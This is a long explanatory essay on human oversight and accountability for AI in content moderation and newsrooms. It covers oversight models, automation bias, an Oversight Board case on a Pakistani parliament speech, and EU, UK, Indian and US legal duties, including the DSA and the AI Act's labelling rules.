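# Human oversight and accountability for AI in journalism and content moderation

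## What does human oversight of AI mean on a platform and in a newsroom?

Social media platforms use software to decide which posts stay online, and news publishers use it to research, translate, summarise and draft. Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop such a system, including by choosing its design and rules. Human review is the narrower practice of having a person examine one output or decision, before or after it takes effect. A company can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, engineers who retune a spam filter every week oversee it without reading most of what it deletes. A contract moderator may review several hundred posts in a shift but have no say over the filter. Accountability also requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences.

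Some definitions are stricter. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The briefing, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, focuses on real-time oversight because a person can then still stop an output before it affects anyone. Newsrooms mostly try to review outputs at that stage, while platforms often act first and have people review the decisions afterwards.

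### The life of a post

Before anyone uploads a post, people have already made decisions that affect how the platform will handle it. Staff write the platform's rules and label old posts to train classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post is to break a given rule. They also set the score thresholds above which the software acts by itself or sends the post to a person.

Classifiers score each post when it arrives. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to examine its moderation decisions, describes three outcomes in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*: the post stays up, comes down or goes to human review. Suppose a platform removes every post that scores above 0.95 for incitement and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer. A post at 0.80 goes to a person. If an engineer lowers the upper threshold to 0.75, the platform removes that post, and every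 other post between 0.75 and 0.95, without human review. That one change may decide more cases than a moderator could in a year.

Users can also report a post, which prompts a new review by a person or software. The reviewer may leave the post alone, delete it, label it, limit its reach or suspend the account, and may refer hard cases to specialists in the policy, the language or the country. The platform then notifies the user who posted it of any restriction. That user can appeal, usually to the platform and sometimes to an outside body, and a person may again review the case. EU law closely regulates the notice and the appeal.

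Reviewers on this route see only what software has flagged or a user has reported. They can clear a post that a classifier flagged wrongly, but they never see a harmful post that no classifier flags and no user reports.

### The life of an AI-assisted article

An article begins when someone decides to produce it. A reporter may use AI to search many documents, transcribe an interview or translate a statement, and can check each result against the original. Software may then produce a draft, a summary or a headline, which the reporter rewrites or discards. An editor reads the piece, questions the facts and decides whether to publish it. If readers or people in the story complain after publication, the editor can correct the text, add a note or withdraw the article.

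Approval at the end is a weak check on mistakes from earlier stages that don't show in the text. If the software mistranslates a quotation during research, the editor sees a normal English sentence, and only someone who goes back to the recording will notice the error.

Large news organisations rely heavily on human checks before publication. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that Reuters automates parts of its financial reporting for speed and has journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication. The BBC uses AI for summaries, editing and translation, and requires human review. Outsiders cannot tell from these rules how long the checks take or what they catch.

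### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches to oversight, which differ in how close the person stands to each decision.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. For example, a moderator confirms each deletion, or an editor reads each machine translation before publication. According to the expert group's guidelines, reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

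With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A platform's staff might sample a classifier's deletions every day and switch off a rule that has started to delete news reports. In a newsroom, automated sports results might go straight to the website while editors watch the feed. The expert group also included intervention during system design in its definition, whereas *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people on the loop mainly as supervisors who intervene only when necessary.

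A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, when, and for what. For example, an editor-in-chief might bar AI from drafting investigations, or a policy chief might let classifiers delete spam on their own but require a person to review threats of violence. One organisation can use all three arrangements at once, and people often say "we keep a human in the loop" loosely to mean any of them.

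Human oversight can also describe someone who only approves. A moderator who confirms whatever the classifier proposes is formally in the loop, and so is an editor who signs off a stack of translations without opening the originals. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which psychologists call automation bias, the process is effectively automated. The EDPS's example is Durham Constabulary, an English police force that began using software in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the score. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of excessive reliance, since the scores may have been right, and the EDPS claims only that concerns about such reliance emerged. Its advice is still sensible, which is that organisations should treat a system as fully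 automated, with safeguards to match, when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

Some reviewers see the problem but lack the power to act on it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it.

### What is the person there to do?

How useful a human reviewer is depends on the job they are given, and rules that require a reviewer often don't specify that job. *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons a regulator might want a person in an automated process. Five of them apply most directly to posts and articles.

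The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. The software may get facts wrong, be biased against a group, or apply a sound rule where it doesn't fit, as when a classifier treats a journalist's quotation of a threat as a threat. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much review helped, but reviewers still missed many false accusations.

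A person may also be there to give reasons, so that those affected by a decision can accept or contest it, but human review does not automatically provide them. In an earlier case, two of Meta's reviewers wrongly found that a news post broke the company's ban on praising terrorist groups. Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain the mistake because moderators do not have to record their reasons beyond classifying the post. The Board had to rely on the outcome, and took the double error as a sign that reviewers did not understand the rule and its exception for reporting.

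Dignity is harder to define. Some people hold that a machine's judgement on a serious matter treats the person being judged as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human matters because he or she can hear the user's side and consider the circumstances, neither of which a moderator does without reading the appeal.

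Oversight also involves accountability. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer might fairly be blamed for a decision if he or she had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, the reviewer becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that others designed and bought. A night editor with a minute to review each machine-written story would be in that position.

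The last of the five is friction, which means deliberately slowing the process. A pause gives people time to notice a problem, but it can last far too long. In a case about a documentary on child abuse in Pakistan, the Oversight Board was alarmed that Meta had taken 18 months to reach a decision, by which time the video had 21.8 million views. The Board's majority thought the video should stay up. If it had been as harmful as the minority believed, nearly all the damage would have happened before the decision.

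The other four roles are to take over when the system breaks down, to help users deal with the system, to preserve jobs, and to stand in as proof that somebody did something. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this last role.

These purposes call for different designs. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its result but doesn't need the power to change it. A liability sponge only needs to be present. If a platform made moderators write a paragraph on every removal, users would get better explanations, but moderators would get through fewer posts, so more mistakes might stand. Extra review can also burden the reviewers. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, York and McSherry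 (2026) criticise automated systems for misjudging language and context, but count it as a real benefit that software can spare people from looking at horrific material for little pay. A rule that required a person to review every post to protect users' dignity would send that material back to the moderators.

### The Pakistani parliament speech

One Facebook post from 2023 went through most of these arrangements. On 16 May, days after the arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a video of a politician addressing parliament. He compared the country's crisis to a flood and cited what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the Nile. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said conditions would not improve until the country hanged "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges,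 50 bureaucrats". Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September as a possible breach of the company's rules. Each flag created a report for review, and front-line moderators reviewed two of them. One moderator found no violation, while the other found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

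The outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an additional level of review, so the video stayed online while that review was pending. If a private user had posted the same clip, the adverse finding would presumably have brought it down. People at Meta had therefore made the decisive choice earlier, when they selected which accounts would get the additional review.

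Meta's policy and subject experts then cleared the post. They considered the whole ten-minute video, in which the politician included himself among those who deserved to be hanged, and the caption, which reported the speech without endorsing it. Meta's rules allowed threatening language in posts that raise awareness, such as news reports. At the time, this exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidance for reviewers, which users could not see. Meta also told the Board that front-line reviewers struggle to distinguish credible threats from heated rhetoric, and that only its expert teams had classed this speech as rhetoric.

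Meta itself referred the case to the Oversight Board, citing a tension between free expression and safety. The Board asked Meta 18 written questions and consulted experts on Pakistani politics and language. On 4 April 2024, it upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up. Meta must follow the Board's ruling but not its recommendations. The Board stressed how much such speech deserves protection before an election, but Pakistan had voted eight weeks earlier. The delay did no harm only because the video had stayed online throughout.

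The two moderators reached opposite verdicts, though a human had reviewed the post each time. The expert teams and the Board had context and time, and the Board published its reasons, but few posts can get that kind of review.

### Publisher and host

Two organisations handled that video in different roles. The news outlet chose the speech, wrote a caption and published both under its own name. Meta hosted the post and examined it only after software flagged it.

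A publisher chooses each article and is legally and professionally responsible for it. A newsroom that runs a hundred pieces a day can assign an editor to each, and if it stops doing so, that is a decision about money or speed. A platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so people examine a fraction, and the rest of its oversight has to rely on rules, thresholds, samples and appeals. Platforms also influence what people see by ranking posts, but they do not commission or approve posts one by one, so an editor's standard of care cannot simply carry over to them.

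AI strains the publisher's side of this contrast. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ole Reissmann, director of AI at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, complains about handing journalism to an outside AI system that reassembles it and then "attaches our name and our brand to it". Inside the newsroom, software can produce summaries and translations faster than editors can read them. Ramaa Sharma, the institute's researcher, spoke to 20 senior editors, technology leaders and academics in 13 countries. Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*, a summary of her work, reports that most still govern AI with basic guidance and an assurance that a person stays involved, and that many now consider this inadequate for the risks.

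## What must platforms do by law when they moderate automatically?

No general rule of EU law requires human review before software deletes a post, hides it from other users or suspends the account behind it. But platforms must disclose their use of automation, explain each restriction to the user and involve qualified staff if the user complains. Stricter rules apply to copyright, terrorist content and news outlets.

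Most of these duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* page, it applies generally from 17 February 2024, but could apply earlier to designated services. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2022) defines content moderation as activities "whether automated or not", so a platform's duties still apply when it uses software to moderate.

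A service's legal duties depend on what it does and how large it is. A company that stores users' material must explain its restrictions. If it also spreads that material to the public, it must run a complaints system, unless it is a micro or small enterprise. Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also report on their moderators and pay for a yearly audit.

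### What platforms must tell users

Article 14 requires a platform to describe its moderation tools in its terms and conditions, including "algorithmic decision-making, and human review". The platform must also enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression and the media, even when a classifier deletes a video with no staff involved. Software that deleted every video containing the word "bomb" would probably fail that test, but the platform could fix this by retraining the software, without assigning anyone to check each removal.

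Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that deletes a user's video to give the user a statement of reasons by the time the deletion takes effect. The platform must explain what it restricted, which facts it relied on, which law or term the video broke and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation to find the video or decide what to do with it. The duty extends to less visible measures, such as demoting a post, hiding an author's posts without telling them ("shadow banning") or cutting off advertising income. Bulk deceptive advertising, for example from bots and fake accounts, is exempt.

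If another user had reported the video as illegal, Article 16(6) would require the platform to tell that user too about any automation it used to handle the report.

These notices disclose very little about the human review. A platform does not have to give the classifier's score, the threshold or the time a moderator spent. If a moderator approves the software's proposal after two seconds, the platform can truthfully report that a person took part, and the user cannot tell whether the review was careful.

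Article 15 also requires platforms to publish a report on their moderation as a whole at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must cover their purposes, indicators of their accuracy, their possible error rate and any safeguards. It must also give the number of complaints and the number of decisions the platform reversed. Readers can use these figures to calculate the share of complaints that led to a reversal, but this is not the error rate for all removals, because the users who complain are not a random sample.

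The user in Ghent has one right to reach a person without filing a complaint. Article 12 requires every service to offer a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, though the person who answers need not have any power over the video.

### Complaints and outside disputes

The DSA requires human involvement in the decision itself only after a complaint. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to challenge, electronically and free of charge, a removal, a suspension or a loss of income. People who reported a post can use the same system if the platform refused to act. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, and it must send every complainant a reasoned answer. Article 20(6) requires platforms to have "appropriately qualified staff" supervise these decisions and bars them from relying on automation alone.

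Enarsson, a legal scholar at Umeå University, finds that the DSA mainly makes very large platforms responsible for transparency. Part of the responsibility shifts to users, who must take steps such as requesting human review of automated decisions. Users who don't understand the notice, or who decide that one lost comment isn't worth the trouble, may get no human review.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an out-of-court body, whether or not they have complained to the platform first. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators certify these bodies, which must be independent of both sides and must not tie their members' pay to the outcome. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind it, so it can lose and still leave the video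 down. Article 21 has no clause on automation like the one in Article 20(6), but its conditions on members' pay and expertise imply that people will resolve the disputes.

Practice under the DSA is still developing. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* describes talks on common standards between platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission. One aim is to give users access to an independent review of account suspensions. Suspensions may be harder for outsiders to judge than a single deleted post, because they can depend on months of activity that only the platform has records of.

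### Staff, languages and managers

Very large online platforms must publish more detailed moderation reports, at least every six months. Article 42(2) requires them to state what staff they dedicate to moderation in the EU for each official language, and to describe the qualifications, language skills, training and support of those staff. They must also report the accuracy of their automated tools for each language.

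An average can hide a bad result in a small language. Suppose software makes 99 percent of its decisions on English posts and gets 98 percent of those right. The other 1 percent are on Estonian posts, and it gets only 60 percent of those right. Its overall accuracy is 97.6 percent, and readers can see that it gets two in every five Estonian decisions wrong only if the figures are broken down by language.

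Article 42(2) sets no minimum number of moderators, however, so a platform that truthfully reports a single Estonian-speaking moderator has met the reporting duty. Platforms also supply the figures themselves. Zornetta (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that outsiders could never authenticate the voluntary reports platforms published before the DSA, and that the first compulsory audits show reliability is still a problem under the new law.

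The DSA sets stricter requirements for senior managers. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services, including their moderation systems, pose to society. Article 41 requires a compliance department that is independent of operations and whose head reports directly to the company's management body. That body is accountable for these arrangements and must review the risk policies at least once a year. Senior managers can change a threshold that decides thousands of cases, but individual users have no way to bring a case to them.

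### Could data protection law require more?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, looks stricter. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If this covers moderation, a classifier that deletes posts on its own might be illegal.

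The leading case on Article 22 of the GDPR concerned credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used software to calculate how likely people were to repay a loan, and a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though SCHUFA had not refused the loan. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

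The argument for applying this to moderation is that a post linked to an identifiable account is personal data, and deleting it is a form of processing. On this argument, if a classifier's score determines the outcome, the score counts as the decision, even if a moderator formally confirms it. The deletion has legal effects because the platform is enforcing a contract, its terms and conditions, against the user.

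The point about personal data is sound, because the GDPR's definitions are broad and the DSA leaves the GDPR in force. Treating the classifier's score as a decision reasonably extends the judgment, but SCHUFA's software predicted how a person would behave, while a classifier often scores only a post.

The claim about legal effects is the weakest part. Before the judgment, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance that limited "similarly significant" effects to those important enough to deserve attention. A journalist's loss of an account, with its archive and audience, easily meets that standard, but the loss of a one-line comment about football probably doesn't. If every act under a contract counted as a legal effect, the standard would exclude hardly anything on a platform.

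Even where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it does not require a person to decide every removal. It permits automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and the DSA's notices and complaints system could serve as those safeguards. Arguably, though, the DSA only regulates what platforms were already doing, since it never expressly authorises automated removal. A platform might also claim that it needs automated decisions to perform its contract with the user, but Article 22(3) would entitle the user to human intervention on request. In both cases, human review would come after the automated decision. Automated decisions about posts on religion, health or politics are harder to justify, because Article 22(4) allows decisions based on such sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

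The SCHUFA judgment causes the most difficulty for platforms whose reviewers only approve the software's decisions. Such a platform would be unwise to rely on a person's presence alone and would need evidence that reviewers can and do overrule the software, although frequent agreement with it doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking.

### Copyright, terrorism and news outlets

The 2019 Copyright Directive has the clearest requirement for human review. Its Article 17 makes platforms liable for users' unlicensed uploads unless they make efforts to obtain permission and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. This pushes platforms towards filters, which can recognise a song in a video but may miss that the video is a lawful parody. Article 17(9) makes decisions to block or remove an upload subject to human review. When Poland challenged the directive, the Court of Justice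 treated this review as part of the complaints procedure that protects users from wrongful blocking. A filter can therefore block a parody first, and a person reviews it after the user complains.

Under Article 5 of Regulation 2021/784, on terrorist content, hosting services that a national authority has found to be exposed to such content must take measures against it. They can choose which measures to take and don't have to use automated tools. If they do, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing lawful material. A platform might provide oversight by testing a tool on samples every week. Verification suggests checking individual cases, for example by having a person confirm that a flagged video is propaganda and not a news report about it. The article doesn't explicitly require this before each removal.

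The same regulation gives platforms one hour to remove content after a public authority has examined it and issued a removal order. This leaves platforms little time to form their own view. Critics fear that the deadline encourages them to rely on automated tools and so remove too much.

Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, news outlets can get a warning before a very large online platform restricts them. To qualify, an outlet declares itself to the platform as a media service. If the platform then plans to suspend the outlet's account or restrict its content for breaking the terms and conditions, it must send the outlet its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. Other users get reasons only when the restriction takes effect. The platform must also give priority to the outlet's complaints.

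Article 18 does not expressly require a person at the platform to read the outlet's reply to a warning, although a reply would be of little use otherwise. To get the warning, the outlet must declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control, but the platform makes no similar declaration.

### Why the AI Act's oversight rule does not apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people who use them can understand, override and stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing, but not content moderation. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to add social media platforms' recommender systems, which rank posts rather than remove them, but the final agreement left them out.

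Lawmakers relied on the DSA instead. For AI that very large platforms build into their services, Recital 118 of the AI Act points to the DSA's risk rules, unless significant risks appear that those rules do not cover. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list under Article 7, but only within areas already on the list. Moderation would have to fit under a heading such as democratic processes, which would be hard to justify for a classifier that removes counterfeit goods.

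### India, the United Kingdom and the United States

Rule 4(4) of India's Information Technology Rules, as issued in 2021, requires large social media companies to try to detect child sexual abuse material, depictions of rape and exact copies of content they have already removed. They must provide "appropriate human oversight" of these measures and periodically review the automated tools for accuracy, fairness, bias and effects on privacy. A company could meet these requirements by auditing the tools well, without having people review individual removals.

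Under India's Rule 4(8), a large company that removes a post on its own initiative for breaking certain rules must notify the user beforehand and give reasons. It must also let the user dispute the removal, under the oversight of the company's Resident Grievance Officer. Unlike the DSA, the rule puts a particular officer in charge of the dispute process, but it doesn't require that officer to decide each case.

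In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run a procedure for complaints, including those from users who believe detection software took down their content in a way the terms of service did not allow. The regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice, and a platform that follows them is treated as having met the related duties. The codes on illegal content that took effect in March 2025 largely let platforms choose whether to moderate with people or software.

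Those codes are more specific about hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Ofcom recommends that human moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches, depending on how accurate the technology is. Human review can therefore decrease as the software improves, which also limits how many of these images moderators have to see.

US federal law imposes no general duty on platforms to have a person review moderation decisions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, whether a person or a program removes it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but does not require a human reviewer.

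Some states have gone further on procedure. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, but it does not require a person to decide those appeals. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to the law back to the lower courts, and the majority described a platform's curation of its feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. That would make a broad federal duty of human review hard to defend, at least if it covered how platforms choose posts rather than how they handle complaints.

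### A person on every appeal?

The main dispute in the EU is over how much human work Article 20(6) requires once a user complains. On a strict reading, a qualified person must examine each appeal. On a systemic reading, qualified people must supervise the appeals system but can leave many individual decisions to software.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Griffin and Stallman ask whether the requirement entitles users to have a human moderator review every decision on request, and whether it should. They prefer a systemic reading, under which knowledgeable staff should monitor the process, improve its explanations to users and help train the software. They think this would achieve more than having a large workforce reread posts. They consider the most relevant purposes of human involvement under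 the DSA to be improving the systems and giving users proper justifications, and they doubt that a hurried, poorly paid moderator adds much dignity to the process.

The wording gives some support to both readings. The clause on automation applies to "the decisions" that platforms send to complainants, which favours the strict reading because each complainant receives a decision. Recital 58 in the preamble also mentions "human review where automated means are used", but it applies that review to the complaints systems, not to each complaint. The binding article requires supervision, although lawmakers had used the words "human review" in the Copyright Directive three years earlier.

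Suppose software rejects 10,000 appeals in a week, and qualified staff examine 200 of them, find a fault and retrain the software. This will benefit next week's users, but software alone decided the 9,800 appeals that nobody examined. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "not solely on the basis of automated means", even if the supervision was good.

The stronger interpretation is therefore that a person must contribute something to each decision, though the article does not require a full rehearing. Software could sort appeals, collect context and draft an answer, and a qualified person with time to disagree could then decide. Article 20(6) makes no exception for decisions in the user's favour, perhaps because someone else may have reported the post and have an interest in the result. On this interpretation, software alone could not restore even posts it had obviously removed by mistake,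 though platforms might reasonably want it to.

The systemic reading still has a practical advantage. A platform that hires thousands of people to spend ten seconds on each appeal formally satisfies the strict reading, but it may correct fewer errors than a small expert team would. Regulators who adopt the strict reading will have to check how much time, training and authority reviewers have, as well as whether a person was present.

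The Commission can now examine this in its evaluation of the DSA, which covers internal complaint handling and out-of-court disputes. The Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026, with a deadline of 22 January 2027, and aims to complete the evaluation by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026). The evaluation will also attract people who want fewer duties of any kind. According to Scott (2026), in *The EU’s Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, the US administration has targeted the review as a chance to roll the law back with allies in Europe. Scott blames much of the DSA's weak effect on EU countries, several of which were slow to give their Digital Services Coordinators the power to act.

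## What must publishers do by law and by professional code?

EU law does not require a person to read an AI-written news article before publication. Since 2 August 2026, however, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required publishers to tell readers that AI produced such an article, unless they have had a person review it and have taken editorial responsibility for it. Professional codes are vaguer about review, but some expect publishers to disclose the use of AI even when an editor has checked the text.

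### The labelling rule and its exception

The duty to label falls on the deployer, the AI Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The duty covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that the deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains these terms in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which came out on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the article means.

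The European Commission reads the terms broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include politics, the courts, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission's examples of texts covered by the rule include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. It is less clear whether it covers a routine football report.

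A publisher can leave out the label only if two conditions are both met: someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If a newspaper publishes an AI article that nobody has read, the article needs a label even though the newspaper is responsible for it. AI articles on a health website also need labels if nobody accepts legal responsibility for them, even if a doctor has checked them carefully. One sentence in the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, omits editorial responsibility and exempts any text that has had human review or editorial control. Publishers shouldn't rely on that sentence, because the Act joins the two conditions with "and".

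The Act therefore rewards review without requiring it. A publisher that puts out a thousand unreviewed AI articles a day complies with Article 50(4) if it labels each one. The strength of the incentive depends on how readers respond to the labels. If they avoid labelled articles, publishers have a reason to pay editors to check AI text, or to claim that editors did. If they ignore the labels, publishers have little reason under Article 50(4) to do so. Article 50(4) does not make publishers liable for factual errors in either case. Those remain a matter for defamation law, press codes and the publisher's own standards.

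The exception also means that readers can't tell from a missing label whether AI was involved. An article without a label may have been written entirely by people, or written entirely by AI and then checked by an editor.

The rule is stricter for pictures, audio and video. The deployer must disclose that an image is AI-generated if it resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic, even if an editor has approved it. A newspaper could therefore run a reviewed AI article about a minister without a label, but would have to label a realistic AI portrait of the minister beside it.

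### What counts as review

The European Commission describes human review under the exception as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of a text, and uses that authority.

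Spell-checking does not qualify as review, and neither does a check by a second AI system, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance. These exclusions address reviewers who approve whatever the software gives them. But the Commission sets no minimum time for a review, so a dispute over whether an editor had read a story properly would depend on circumstances, such as how many other stories she approved in the same hour.

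The Commission also lets media service providers, the EU's legal term for publishers and broadcasters, rely on their existing editorial procedures. The better reading is that these procedures qualify only if they include someone engaging with each text. A newspaper whose established practice is to check one in twenty of its automated company reports could argue that none of them needs a label, because its editors control the whole stream through instructions, samples and the power to stop publication. That is a reasonable description of a human on the loop, but it fits the Act less well, because the exemption is for content that "has undergone" review or control, and nobody has examined nineteen of every twenty reports.

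The exception no longer applies if AI substantively changes a text after an editor has approved it. Many publishing systems can rewrite headlines for search engines or shorten articles for an app, and these steps often come last. An AI tool that turns "Minister denies taking bribes" into "Minister in bribery scandal" has changed the substance. The publisher can solve this by having someone check the new version or by labelling it. Correcting a comma presumably doesn't end the exception, since the Commission refers to substantive interventions.

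### Whose duty is it?

When a staff journalist uses AI under an employer's instructions and control, the employer, not the journalist, is the deployer. The European Commission treats freelancers the same way when they operate the system on the publisher's behalf and under its responsibility and control. A reporter who forgets a label may have broken the publisher's own rules, but the duty under Article 50(4) belongs to the company.

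It is harder to say who the deployer is when a freelancer uses her own AI tool without telling the newspaper that buys the finished article. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that orders an advertisement but has no say in how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By analogy, the freelancer might be the deployer here, since she uses AI professionally and decides how. The newspaper should still ask its contributors whether they use AI, because an editor who mistakes a machine's draft for a reporter's own work may not think to check whether the quotations are real.

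The same focus on control explains why a platform is not the deployer of AI text that its users post. The Commission encourages a platform that only distributes other people's content to preserve their labels, but does not hold it responsible under Article 50(4).

Editorial responsibility requires ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review, regardless of who operated the software. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it, and the Commission wants the holder's contact details to be public and easy to find. The holder need not work in the media. For example, a listed company can publish an AI-written sustainability report without a label if its compliance staff have reviewed it and the company takes responsibility for it.

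Readers thus know whom to hold to account, but the legal notice may name only a company. That is enough for the exception, though it doesn't tell readers who read the article before publication. At least under this rule, a publisher will also find it harder to shift liability onto a junior editor, because approving a text does not make that editor ultimately responsible for it in law.

### Three articles and the test

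A newspaper might use AI to translate a news agency's story and have an editor read the full translation. The Commission lists a reviewed AI translation of a human-written article among its examples of text that needs no label, provided that someone holds editorial responsibility. But reading the translation may not meet the standard of examining the substance, because a fluent mistranslation doesn't show in the English text. To meet it, the editor should compare at least the quotations, names and figures with the original, or ask a colleague who knows the language. If the agency had made the AI translation and the newspaper only passed it on, the agency would probably be the deployer.

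An automated market report that nobody reads before publication needs an AI label if a language model writes it and its subject is of public interest, as financial news often is. The publisher's editorial responsibility meets only one of the two conditions for omitting the label. Approving the prompt in advance or checking the reports on the website every evening does not meet the other. Older software that inserts share prices into fixed sentences may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Whether an unread report needs a label therefore depends partly on the technology that produced it.

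In the remaining example, software adds a three-line summary to a human-written article that the editor has already approved. The summary is AI text on a matter of public interest and the editor has never seen it, so it needs a label unless someone checks it against the article before publication. A label on the summary is enough, because summarising the article does not turn the article into AI text. Checking three lines takes about a minute, and most newsrooms would presumably prefer that to a label at the top of the page. The difficulty is making sure that someone checks every new summary, including any that the software produces after the reporter updates the article.

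### The code of practice and the fight over records

Publishers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary and, according to the Commission, adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing makes oversight more predictable, because authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Publishers that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and may have to answer more questions.

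For text, signatories agree to put an icon or equivalent label where readers will notice it without clicking, such as above the article or near the headline. They may label only the part that AI produced. The EU offers free icons, which include the words "AI generated" or "AI modified" because people in user tests understood labels with words better than those without.

For journalists, the main dispute was over how a publisher should prove that someone had reviewed an unlabelled article. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, proposed written procedures and records. According to *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, by the Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists, a publisher would have had to identify its editor-in-chief and describe its organisational, technical and human measures for review. It would also have had to record the date of approval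 and a reference to the final version of the content.

The unions objected that this would let the state supervise editorial decisions indirectly. Sweden and Norway protect press freedom in their constitutions, and editors there are already responsible under national law and press ethics for what they publish. The unions argued that requiring paperwork to use a journalistic exception would interfere with that freedom and weaken the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They proposed that certain media with legal responsibility for their content be presumed to exercise editorial control.

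The concern about indirect supervision is serious. If a newspaper were investigating the government, an official who demanded its log of who approved which version, and when, could learn a good deal about the investigation. The records would also have proved less than they seemed to, because a dated approval doesn't show that the editor read the text.

The proposed presumption is harder to defend because it would treat a publisher's legal responsibility as proof that someone had controlled the text, although the Act makes these separate conditions. The unions cited Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act as a rule that already singles out responsible media, but even that article requires an outlet to declare that people review or control its AI-generated content.

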